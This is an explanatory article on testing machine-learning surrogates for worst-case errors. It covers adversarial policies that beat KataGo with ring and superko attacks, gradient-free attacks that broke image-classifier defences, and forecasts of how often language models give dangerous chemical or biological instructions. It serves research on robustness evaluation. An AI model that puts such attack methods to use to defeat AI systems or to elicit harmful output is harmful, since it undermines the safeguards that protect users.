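That program was KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 × 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling all the empty points next to it, called its "liberties". A group that encloses two separate empty points, or "eyes", is normally safe because the opponent can't fill both at once.

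For every Go position, there is a correct answer to who would win if both sides played perfectly. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so exact search can't compute the answer for most of them. KataGo's creator says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that the largest board with a full proof is 5 × 5, or possibly 5 × 6. The exact solvers in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) work on the full board, but only on the narrower problem of whether a particular group can survive.

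KataGo's neural network is a surrogate for the missing answer. Given a position, it returns a probability for each possible next move (the policy) and an estimate of each player's chance of winning (the value). It learns both in a loop:

1. KataGo plays games against itself, searching ahead before each move.
2. The network learns to predict who won each game and which moves the search preferred.
3. The improved network plays the next games.

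This makes the estimates accurate on average over positions from KataGo's games against itself. The training labels come from the same games, so if both copies wrongly rate a group as safe, neither will play to capture it, its owner may well win, and the result will seem to confirm the mistake.

During play, KataGo improves on the network's estimates with a tree search. From the current position, the search repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

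Q + c·P·√N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average estimate over the positions examined after that move, P is the policy's probability for it, n is how often the search has tried it, N is the total for all moves, and c is a constant. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the estimate updates the averages along the path. Each such pass is a "visit". Search can correct the network's mistake if it gets as far as positions that the network judges correctly. If the network is wrong about nearly everything within reach, the average will be wrong too.

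### Training an opponent for one victim

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, the victim. They could run the victim's network on any position but had no access to its weights. In a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The adversary was trained with an adapted version of KataGo's own training method. It played against the victim, KataGo, instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves. Its search used the victim's network to predict the victim's replies. The adversary started from random weights and first played an early, weak version of KataGo. As it began to win, it faced stronger versions, and then victims that used more search.

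The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, and its training took 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. It won by getting KataGo to pass, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues patched this by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

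They trained another adversary against the patched version, this time with about 14% of KataGo's training computation. It searched with 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last two rows are for KataGo without the patch. At 4,096 visits, the adversary beat that version in 97.3% of games. A result of 72% over 50 games is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 84%, so the decline between the last two rows could be chance. Search helps overall, but 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, and at 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans.

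The adversary plays badly. A novice on the research team beat it convincingly. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, this test was slightly unfair because the adversary's search modelled its human opponent as KataGo. But other novices also beat it when it was open to the public on a Go server. The adversary wins against KataGo by steering the game to positions that KataGo misjudges. More search didn't improve its results, which suggests that it doesn't win by reading further ahead. In the equilibrium terms used for cyber-defence games, its win rate against KataGo is a lower bound on how exploitable KataGo is.

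### Groups that form a ring

*Adversarial policies in Go* includes an expert's commentary on a typical game. The adversary plays poor moves from the beginning, and by move 9 KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 90%. From move 20, the adversary starts to build a group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring. Meanwhile, the adversary encircles the ring from outside and finally captures it.

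For most of such a game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. Often the estimate falls only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring.

In ordinary positions, a few rules of thumb are enough to judge whether a group is safe. One of them is for spotting false eyes, which look like eyes but don't protect a group. An eye is usually false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. But in a group that loops back on itself, two eyes that look false can be real. Players call this shape a two-headed dragon. Wu says in the Go Magic interview that such shapes probably appear in KataGo's training games, but very rarely, so the network applies what it learned from ordinary groups and gets them wrong.

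Researchers don't know exactly what the network computes in these positions. A comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* suggests that it passes a partial count of eyes from stone to stone. In a ring, the count would travel around and include the same eye several times. Since groups with two or more eyes almost always survive, the network would then evaluate the ring as certain to survive. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on pairs of positions that differed by a single stone, which determined whether the ring was closed. The activity was similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly in layer 26. This is consistent with a specific faulty calculation but doesn't identify it.

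### People can copy the attack

One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that had no connection to the team. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

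The adversary transferred only weakly to other programs. Without further training, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman. These rates are low, but a player this weak would be expected to lose every game, and its search was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of those of its actual opponent. People did better because they could adapt. They have used ring attacks to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, so the weakness isn't specific to KataGo.

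### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won 6% of games against the network without search, and none of 50 games when the network used 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

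Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two others.

The second repair alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. During KataGo's training, 18% of its games were against the adversary and the rest were against itself.

The third repair changed the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board step by step, and a ring may be too large for it to recognise. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new program with a vision transformer, in which any point can use information directly from any other. They estimate that with 32,768 visits it plays at the level of top humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

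The table shows how attackers did against each repair after training against it. By the researchers' estimate, KataGo is superhuman from 64 visits upwards.

| Repair | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known bad positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Known bad positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known bad positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
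| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, new attacker | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, new attacker | Ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

All three repairs failed, though to different degrees. The new attacker in the fifth and sixth rows started from a version that had not yet learned the ring attack, and it needed less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the defended program. It stopped improving at a 4% win rate against the defended program at 4,096 visits, whereas the original adversary had won more than 95% of games against the original KataGo at the same number of visits. The nine rounds therefore made KataGo harder to beat when it searches deeply, although the last attacker in the series still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

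The repairs can't be ranked by these win rates, because the attackers had different starting points and amounts of training. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports a 27% win rate for a ring attacker against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits. The 56% win rate against the May 2024 network came from a different attacker, so it doesn't mean that KataGo had become worse.

The vision transformer also lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits to the original adversary, which had never trained against it, so convolution probably isn't what causes the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent with the same strengths and blind spots gives a program little incentive to explore positions like these.

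The "gift" attack uses the superko rule instead of a ring. The rule forbids moves that repeat an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones, apparently playing as if it could then take one back. Superko forbids that recapture, so a group of the attacker's that had looked dead survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. More search by KataGo weakens this attack faster than it weakens the ring attack.

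### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), tried a network that alternates between convolutional and transformer layers. It reduced the measured probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. But they measured this on 24 recorded games of the original adversary, and the earlier repairs had also worked against an attacker that couldn't adapt. Their results also suggest that self-play can't be the whole explanation for the vulnerability, because both their network and a purely convolutional one learned from a million games between strong human players, and the convolutional one was still highly vulnerable. A more general explanation is that rings are rare in human games as well.

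KataGo has continued to improve by the usual measures. Its training site announced stronger networks in March and April 2026. The site's ratings are based on about two million games, all between KataGo networks, so they average over play in which rings hardly ever matter. In summer 2026, KataGo also released networks based on transformers. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, a notice from a service that analyses people's games, reports significantly stronger analysis with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. Tseng and colleagues' experiment suggests that changing the architecture may not remove the weakness, although their transformer was much weaker than these.

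A human also beat KataGo in July 2026, but in a handicap match that tested ordinary strength rather than blind spots. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game and won the next two, as 권 (2026) reported in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*. He had a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he won the second game by simplifying the board early and protecting his lead.

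Wu gives the best account of where the ring problem stands, in the undated Go Magic interview. After training on many more hand-made examples, KataGo correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the problem unsolved, because the network can fail when a ring is large enough and the right combination of other factors is present.

### One missing concept, or many blind spots?

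On an optimistic reading, KataGo lacks only one concept and will learn it from enough examples. Most of the reliable attacks so far are variations on the ring. People learn to defend against it after seeing a few examples, and the differences inside the network are concentrated in a few channels. Wang and colleagues found that attackers needed more computation for each additional percentage point of win rate after the first repair than before it. They think much more training of this kind might make exploiting KataGo require too much computation to be practical.

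The other reading is that closing one region leaves others open, and the history supports this. Researchers found the ring attack only after they had patched the passing trick, and the gift attack after KataGo had trained on rings for a year. Wu gives an example unrelated to these attacks. In a famous problem from the early 1700s, a string of more than a dozen stones looks ready for capture, but capturing it too early loses the fight. KataGo's ordinary networks misjudge the position badly because such strings almost never occur in normal games. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) conjectures that a moderately resourced adversary can exploit every current machine-learning system that does a non-trivial task.

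The second reading fits the evidence better, even for rings alone. The network seems to treat rings as many separate cases, although people see them as one concept. Rings differ in size, the eyes they contain, their liberties and the state of the group inside, and these features combine in a vast number of ways. In the nine-round experiment, KataGo learned to beat each attacker more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, then lost to new versions of the ring that humans find no harder to handle.

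A more direct test would leave some combinations of these features out of training and measure the network's errors on those combinations. If KataGo had learned the concept, its errors would decrease about as much on the omitted rings as on the others. The nine-round experiment was a rough version of this test, but it covered only the few kinds of ring that its attackers happened to find. Training an attacker took 18 times as much computation as training the defence, so a way to produce varied attacks with less computation would make a better test possible. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training against a whole population of strategies, using methods such as PSRO, which might find rings without anyone supplying them.

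Researchers could also train attackers from several starting points against each new KataGo network and record how much computation they need to win half of their games at a fixed number of visits. If the network lacks a single concept, the computation needed should rise steeply once it has learned that concept, whereas if it has many blind spots, the amount should level off as attackers move on to the next one. To test whether attackers can find a different weakness, researchers could count any game in which the attacker captures a ring as a loss for the attacker. Failing to find one would prove little, however, because the last attacker in the nine rounds beat versions of KataGo that three earlier attackers had trained to beat but did poorly against.

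## What sampling, search and proof can each show about the worst case

Testing can show that a surrogate makes a large error, as one lost game does for KataGo. Only some form of proof can rule out such errors, no matter how many attacks have failed. Other methods estimate how common large errors are, or how bad they are likely to get in future use.

### Errors by region

The simplest step beyond a single average is to report the error separately for each part of the input domain (stratified reporting). *A differentiable machine learning small-angle X-ray scattering analysis framework for structure elucidation* (Bånkestad, Barman and colleagues, 2026) does this for a surrogate that predicts how X-rays scatter from lipid nanoparticles, the particles that carry the RNA in some vaccines. The surrogate is a neural network with nine inputs, such as a particle's radius and the thickness of its shell.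 It computes the scattering from a mixture of particle sizes in 2.4 milliseconds, instead of about 49 seconds. On 1,024 test curves, its median relative error was below 0.2%.

They wanted more than an average error because they interpret measurements by running thousands of optimisations on the surrogate, each from a different starting point. If the surrogate were less accurate in some region, an optimiser could find a fit there that the simulator would not reproduce. So for each input, they sorted the test cases by that input's value, divided them into bins, and computed the median and interquartile range of the error in each bin. For most inputs, the error was about the same across the range.

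This makes it unlikely that the surrogate gets much worse towards one end of any of those inputs' ranges. But it could still be wrong in a corner where several inputs are near the ends of their ranges at once. Suppose each input has ten bins, and the error is large only where three of the inputs are all in their top tenth. On average, one of the 1,024 test cases lies in that corner, and there is a 36% chance that none does. The top bin of each of those three inputs holds about 102 cases, so the corner contributes about 1% of them, too few to move the median or the quartiles noticeably.

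There isn't enough data to bin all the inputs jointly, which would solve this. Even with only two bins for each of the nine inputs, there are 512 cells with about two test cases each. There is enough data to bin the inputs in pairs. There are 36 pairs, and a ten-by-ten grid for each pair has about ten cases per cell. Running the simulator on the fits that the optimiser selects would also help. Bånkestad and colleagues sort their best fits to the experimental data into five clusters, and simulating one fit from each would take about four minutes.

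### Lower bounds from search, upper bounds from proof

Every tested input gives a lower bound on the worst-case error, since the worst case is at least as bad as anything found so far. Formal verification gives an upper bound. If L is the largest error found and U is the proven limit, then

L ≤ worst-case error ≤ U

An engineer who can tolerate an error of τ can accept the surrogate if U is at most τ, and has to reject or repair it if L is above τ. If τ lies between the two, the engineer can't yet tell whether the surrogate is acceptable. More searching can only raise L, and more work on the proof can only lower U. When L and U meet, the worst case is known exactly, as it was for many of the DC power-flow networks.

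A wide gap can mean that the search missed the worst inputs, that the proof used loose approximations, or both. The gap alone doesn't show which. For one of the AC power-flow networks, U was about 5,000 times L.

A proof can give a loose bound even for a very simple network. For example, a network that computes max(0, x) − max(0, x) for x between −1 and 1 always outputs 0. But a verifier that bounds the two terms separately gets a range of 0 to 1 for each, so it can only prove that the output lies between −1 and 1. Cutting the range of x into pieces of length h tightens the bound to ±h, so 200 pieces give ±0.01. With ten inputs, cutting every range this finely would produce about 10^23 pieces. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN avoid much of this work, but not all of it.

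An upper bound on the error also requires an exact description of the target. For power-flow surrogates this is a set of equations, and for the collision-avoidance networks it is a complete table. Nobody has a formula for human judgement, so we can only find lower bounds on the error of a reward model that predicts it.

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) points out that search and proof also differ in which claims a counterexample can refute. If a developer says that a classifier gets 90% of images right under attack, one more failure doesn't contradict the claim, which already allows for some. But one counterexample would refute a certificate that no change below a certain size can alter the classifier's answer for a particular image. Searching inside a certified region is therefore a useful test of the verification software.

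### Weak searches

A weak search can give a lower bound far below the true worst-case error. The best-known examples come from research on image classifiers around 2018. Developers had proposed many defences that were supposed to keep a classifier accurate when an attacker changes every pixel slightly, and had reported high accuracy under attack. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) repeated these tests and then tried stronger attacks.

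| Defence | Accuracy under the original kind of attack | Accuracy under stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the image with a generative model (PixelDefend) | 75% | about 10% |
| Clean the image with a trained denoiser | 75% | 0% |
| Resize and pad the image at random | 36% | about 1% |
| Compress the image as a JPEG | 15% | 0% |
| Train on attacked images (adversarial training) | 47% | just under 47% |

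Most attacks follow the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error fastest. JPEG compression has no usable gradient, and PixelDefend's gradient vanishes over the many steps of its cleaning process. The original testers had therefore built their attacks on the undefended classifier and checked whether the same images also fooled the defended one. Uesato and colleagues attacked the complete system with a method called SPSA, which needs no gradient:

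1. Pick a random direction in which every pixel gets slightly brighter or darker.
2. Run the whole system on the image with this change added, and again with it subtracted.
3. Use the difference between the two results to estimate how much the direction helps, and average over many directions.
4. Move the image accordingly, keep it within the permitted size of change, and repeat.

Breaking the denoiser didn't require this, because an ordinary gradient attack on the denoiser and classifier together reduced accuracy to 0%. Another defence used a generative model to detect attacked images. It caught 99.7% of them when the attacker ignored the detector, and none when the attacker also optimised the images to pass the detector.

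Uesato and colleagues call the difference between the true risk and the risk that an attack measures the model's "obscurity" to that attack. Since a search can only underestimate the risk, they suggest asking before the test whether the search would find bad inputs if there were any. For adversarial training, the gradient attack seems to have been able to find them, since SPSA found bad inputs that the gradient attack had missed for only 0.2% of images.

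The length of the search matters too. In *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner*, Shu, Liu and colleagues (2019) varied 12 settings of a computer-generated scene, such as lighting and camera position, to find views in which a classifier fails to recognise an object. The table gives the accuracy of AlexNet, an early image classifier.

| Search method | At the start | 100 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
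|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 64% | 66% | 19% | 2% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 60% | 44% | 30% | 25% |

Reinforcement learning found no weakness in its first 100 steps. Bayesian optimisation found a problem early but still underestimated it after 500 steps.

### How researchers test robustness claims now

*0%, 45%, or 99%*, a 2026 paper on guardrails for language models, describes how researchers in this period first began to require that an attack be adapted to the defence it tests, and then developed standard collections of attacks. The best-known collection is AutoAttack, which users don't need to tune. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), it is the standard tool of RobustBench, the main benchmark for robust image classifiers.

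Standard attacks can also miss inputs that the model gets wrong. Some newer defences give the classifier extra "dummy" classes. An attack that only tries to move an input out of its correct class tends to move it into a dummy class, which does the defender no harm. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) reports that AutoAttack therefore badly overestimates how robust these defences are. Adapting an attack to each new defence by hand avoids the problem but takes a lot of work and insight.

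The software can also be at fault. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, found that many tests use mismatched models, unverified code or unequal computing budgets. Their benchmark, AttackBench, runs attacks under the same conditions and ranks them by how close they come to the best known result. Similar problems affect defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training data. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that, with simple changes, attacks recovered much more data despite most of these defences.

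Better attacks don't fix every flawed test. *0%, 45%, or 99%* tested a language-model defence against the same attack each time, changing only the text that filled one of the defence's internal slots. Depending on that text, the defence's measured benefit was statistically significant in three of four settings or in none.

Jung and Szyller propose planting difficult cases in the training data. They take images close to the boundary between two classes, label them as the wrong one of the two, and train the classifier with its usual defence. They then test how often a small change to a planted image restores its original label. With adversarial training and 1% of the images planted, a small change restored the label for 91.10% of the planted images that the classifier had learned to mislabel. An ordinary attack of the same size succeeded on 36.82% of normal images.

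This comparison probably exaggerates how much the standard test misses. The planted images still look like their original class, so it isn't surprising that a small change restores the original label. The result also comes from a classifier trained on wrong labels, so it isn't a lower bound on the errors of one that people would use.

### Estimating the probability of a rare failure

When inputs arise by chance, how often large errors occur may matter more than the size of the largest one. Random testing can estimate this frequency, but most of its tests fall on inputs where the error is small. Importance sampling and splitting concentrate the tests near the failures, then adjust the estimate to account for the uneven sampling.

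Suppose a surrogate has three inputs, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in normal use. Its error grows with the smallest of the three, and it fails when all three are above 0.95. The failure probability is 0.05³ = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000. In 10,000 random tests, a tester sees 1.25 failures on average and has a 29% chance of seeing none.

Importance sampling works as follows.

1. **Choose a new distribution.** The tester suspects high values, so each input now comes from the top tenth of its range half of the time, instead of a tenth of the time.
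2. **Run the tests.** Each input is above 0.95 with probability 1/4, so a test fails with probability 1/64. In 10,000 tests, that makes about 156 failures.
3. **Weight the failures.** Each failure counts as its probability density in normal use divided by its density in the test. In the top tenth, the test makes each input five times as likely, so the weight is (1/5)³ = 0.008.
4. **Average.** The estimate is 156 × 0.008 / 10,000 = 0.000125.

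The typical error of this estimate is about 8%. Random testing would take about 1.3 million tests to be as precise.

Splitting doesn't require the tester to know where the failures are. It approaches them through a series of increasing error levels.

1. **Select.** Test 1,000 random inputs and keep the 100 with the largest errors. In the example, these are roughly the inputs whose smallest value is above 0.54.
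2. **Multiply.** Copy these inputs and change the copies at random, rejecting any change that takes a copy back below the level, until there are 1,000 varied inputs above it.
3. **Repeat.** Two more rounds raise the level to 0.78 and then to 0.90. Each round reduces the probability by a factor of ten.
4. **Count.** Of the 1,000 inputs above 0.90, about one in eight fails. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.000125.

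This takes about 4,000 tests if one change makes the copies different enough, but it usually takes several times as many.

Both methods can fail without any warning in the results. Suppose the surrogate also fails when all three inputs are below 0.05, which doubles the true failure probability to 0.00025. The importance sampler rarely samples this region, and it has an 81% chance of finding none of these failures in 10,000 tests. Its estimate is then half the true value, but the apparent error is still only 8%. If it finds one, that failure has a weight of 5.8 and raises the estimate to nearly three times the true value.

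Splitting has trouble when the error doesn't rise gradually. If the error is 0.1 everywhere except in a small region where it is 10, there are no intermediate levels to guide the search, and splitting is no better than random testing. Even a correct estimate of the probability of a large error applies only to inputs that arise by chance, not to inputs that an attacker chooses.

### Extrapolating from the largest values seen

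A developer may have only a few hundred test cases for a system that will handle millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the worst case in a large deployment from a small test in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model's output is partly random, so the same query can produce a refusal on most attempts and a harmful answer on a few. They therefore measured, for each query, the probability p that it produces the unwanted behaviour, which gives some information about risk even if no harmful answer appears in the test.

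Their rule comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. They convert each probability to a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and assume that, for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is a straight line, a·ψ + b, with a negative. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score to expect from the worst of n queries:

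ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

This means −ln p shrinks by the same factor every time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a p of 1 in 10,000 and the worst of 1,000 has a p of 1 in 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 3.9, so the worst of 100,000 queries should produce the behaviour about 2% of the time.

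Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried for this task, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

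Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers and checked them for a keyword. The average error in that test was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time that some query would succeed on more than half of its attempts. Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, and they suggest importance sampling as one way to reduce it.

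The forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. This assumption fails when people adapt their queries to the model's answers or find new uses for the model. The forecasts also assume that the tail follows the same pattern beyond the sample as within it. If 1 query in 10,000 belongs to a separate group that works especially well, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of including none of that group, in which case the ten highest scores give no evidence of it.

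### Valid statistics for a tester who adapts

Good testers follow up on suspicious results instead of drawing cases at random, and they stop when they have seen enough. The 3/n rule and ordinary significance tests therefore don't apply. A tester who checks the p-value after every case will eventually get a "significant" result even if nothing is wrong.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) solves this by treating the test as a series of bets. The auditor tries to refute the hypothesis that the system's accuracy is at least q in every group that makes up at least a given share of inputs, such as 5%. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and, before each case, chooses a group to bet against. A wrong answer multiplies the stake by (1 − r)/(1 − q), and a right answer multiplies it by r/q, where r is an accuracy below q that the auditor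 suspects.

For q = 0.83 and r = 0.63, a wrong answer multiplies the stake by 2.18 and a right one by 0.76. If the group's true accuracy is 0.83, the average factor is

0.17 × 2.18 + 0.83 × 0.76 = 1

so the auditor can't expect to gain, whichever groups it picks. If the accuracy is higher, it loses on average. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20. An auditor who gets there can report a failure with 95% confidence, regardless of how it chose the cases or when it stopped. Six wrong answers in 12 cases would be enough.

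Showing that a system has passed is harder than showing that it has failed. To show a pass, Zhou and colleagues test a separate hypothesis, that the auditor will find a weak group within a budget of m cases. They prove that no valid test can usefully reject this hypothesis before the budget is spent, because the auditor might still find a weak group in the remaining cases. A pass therefore always takes at least m cases, whereas in simulations an auditor who already knew the weak group often needed only 15 to 25 to prove a failure.

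The method was also applied to a language-model system that extracts social information, such as a patient's housing situation, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers in 88% of cases overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The adaptive auditor was not given the categories, yet it learned to concentrate on the least accurate ones. It needed fewer cases than auditors with a fixed plan, except those designed with prior knowledge of where to look.

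How much a pass shows depends on the auditor. In the simulations, auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had a weak group. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass implies good performance in every group, but only for auditors that are certain to find a weak group eventually, and only as the budget grows without limit. Even then, the guarantee covers average performance over fairly large groups. If the system always fails in a region that holds 1 in 10,000 inputs, this lowers accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points in a group that contains the region and makes up 5% of inputs.

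### Training against the largest error

If a search can find large errors, its results can also go back into training. Bemporad (2026), in *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds*, alternates between the two:

1. Evaluate the target at an initial set of inputs.
2. Fit the surrogate so that its largest error on these inputs is as small as possible.
3. Search the whole domain for the input where the surrogate's error is largest.
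4. Add that input and the target's value there to the training data.
5. Repeat until the largest error is small enough or the budget runs out, then keep the surrogate with the smallest largest error.

Ordinary training algorithms have trouble with a maximum, because it depends on one input at a time and changes abruptly from one to another. Bemporad replaces it with the smooth function

(1/γ) · ln Σ (exp(γ·e_k) + exp(−γ·e_k))

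where e_k is the signed error at input k. It approaches the largest absolute error as γ grows.

His most demanding example is a controller that normally solves an optimisation problem at every step. The surrogate predicts the controller's output from four inputs. The next table compares his method with ordinary training on random samples.

| Training | Samples | Mean squared error | Largest error found | Training time |
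|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, random samples | 100,000 | 0.00062 | 0.399 | 70 s |
| Smooth maximum, random samples | 100,000 | 0.00053 | 0.398 | 79 s |
| Smooth maximum, with search | 2,000 | 0.00029 | 0.065 | 2,233 s |

The controller may change its output by at most 0.5 per step, so an error of 0.4 is serious even though the mean squared error is tiny. Changing the loss made almost no difference without the search. One likely reason is that the smooth maximum only loosely approximates the true maximum at Bemporad's usual setting of γ = 10. An input with an error of 0.4 counts only about 27 times as much in the sum as one with no error, so a few bad inputs among 100,000 have little influence.

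An engineer can use the resulting bound by treating the surrogate's error as a disturbance. If the original controller tolerates disturbances of up to 0.1 and the surrogate's error never exceeds 0.065, the surrogate can safely replace it. Bemporad also trains a second network to give a tighter bound for each input, and scales that bound up until it covers the largest errors the search finds.

These bounds are guaranteed only if the search finds the true maximum. Bemporad used DIRECT, an algorithm that divides the domain into smaller and smaller boxes, and stopped it after at most 2,000 evaluations. With four inputs, a grid of that many points would have fewer than seven per input. Unless the search found the true maximum, 0.065 is therefore only a lower bound on the worst-case error.

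Bemporad proves that enough evaluations would bring the search within any chosen margin of the true maximum if the slope of the error is bounded. But for this controller, a uniform grid that guaranteed a margin of 0.05 would need about 58 million points if the slope were at most 1, and each additional input would multiply that number. He therefore expects the method to suit small problems, unless a specialised optimiser is available. The mixed-integer programs for DC power flow are an example.

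KataGo's nine rounds of attack and retraining followed the same pattern, but in a domain far too large for any exhaustive search.

### The methods compared

| Method | What it guarantees | What it requires | How the cost grows | Typical false comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | A failure rate below 3/n after n clean tests, with 95% confidence | Inputs drawn as in real use | In proportion to 1/(failure rate), whatever the number of inputs | Thousands of clean tests when someone else will choose the inputs |
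| Error by region | An estimate of the typical error in each region | A good choice of regions | Exponentially with the number of inputs binned jointly | Flat error curves for single inputs, with a bad corner where several meet |
| Directed search | A lower bound on the worst-case error | The target's value at any chosen input | Unpredictably, with no general stopping point | A weak search that finds nothing |
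| Formal verification | An upper bound on the worst-case error | The surrogate's internals and an exact description of the target | Exponentially with network size in the worst case | A proof for a smaller domain or a simplified system |
| Importance sampling | An unbiased estimate of the failure probability, if the test distribution covers every failure | The distribution of inputs in use and a good guess at where failures lie | Slowly if the guess is good | A small margin of error around an estimate that misses a region |
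| Splitting | An estimate of the failure probability | An error that rises gradually towards the failures | Slowly as failures get rarer | A series of levels that leads to only one of several failure regions |
| Tail extrapolation | No guarantee, only a forecast | Future inputs that resemble the tested ones, and a regular tail | Hardly at all, but the forecasts become less reliable | A straight line through ten points |
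| Adaptive auditing | At most a 5% chance of reporting a failure that doesn't exist | A minimum group size, a required accuracy and a capable auditor | With the rarity and subtlety of the weak group | A pass from a weak auditor |
| Worst-case regression | An upper bound, but only if the search is exact | The target's value at any chosen input | Exponentially with the number of inputs, for a guaranteed bound | The largest error found, reported as the largest possible |
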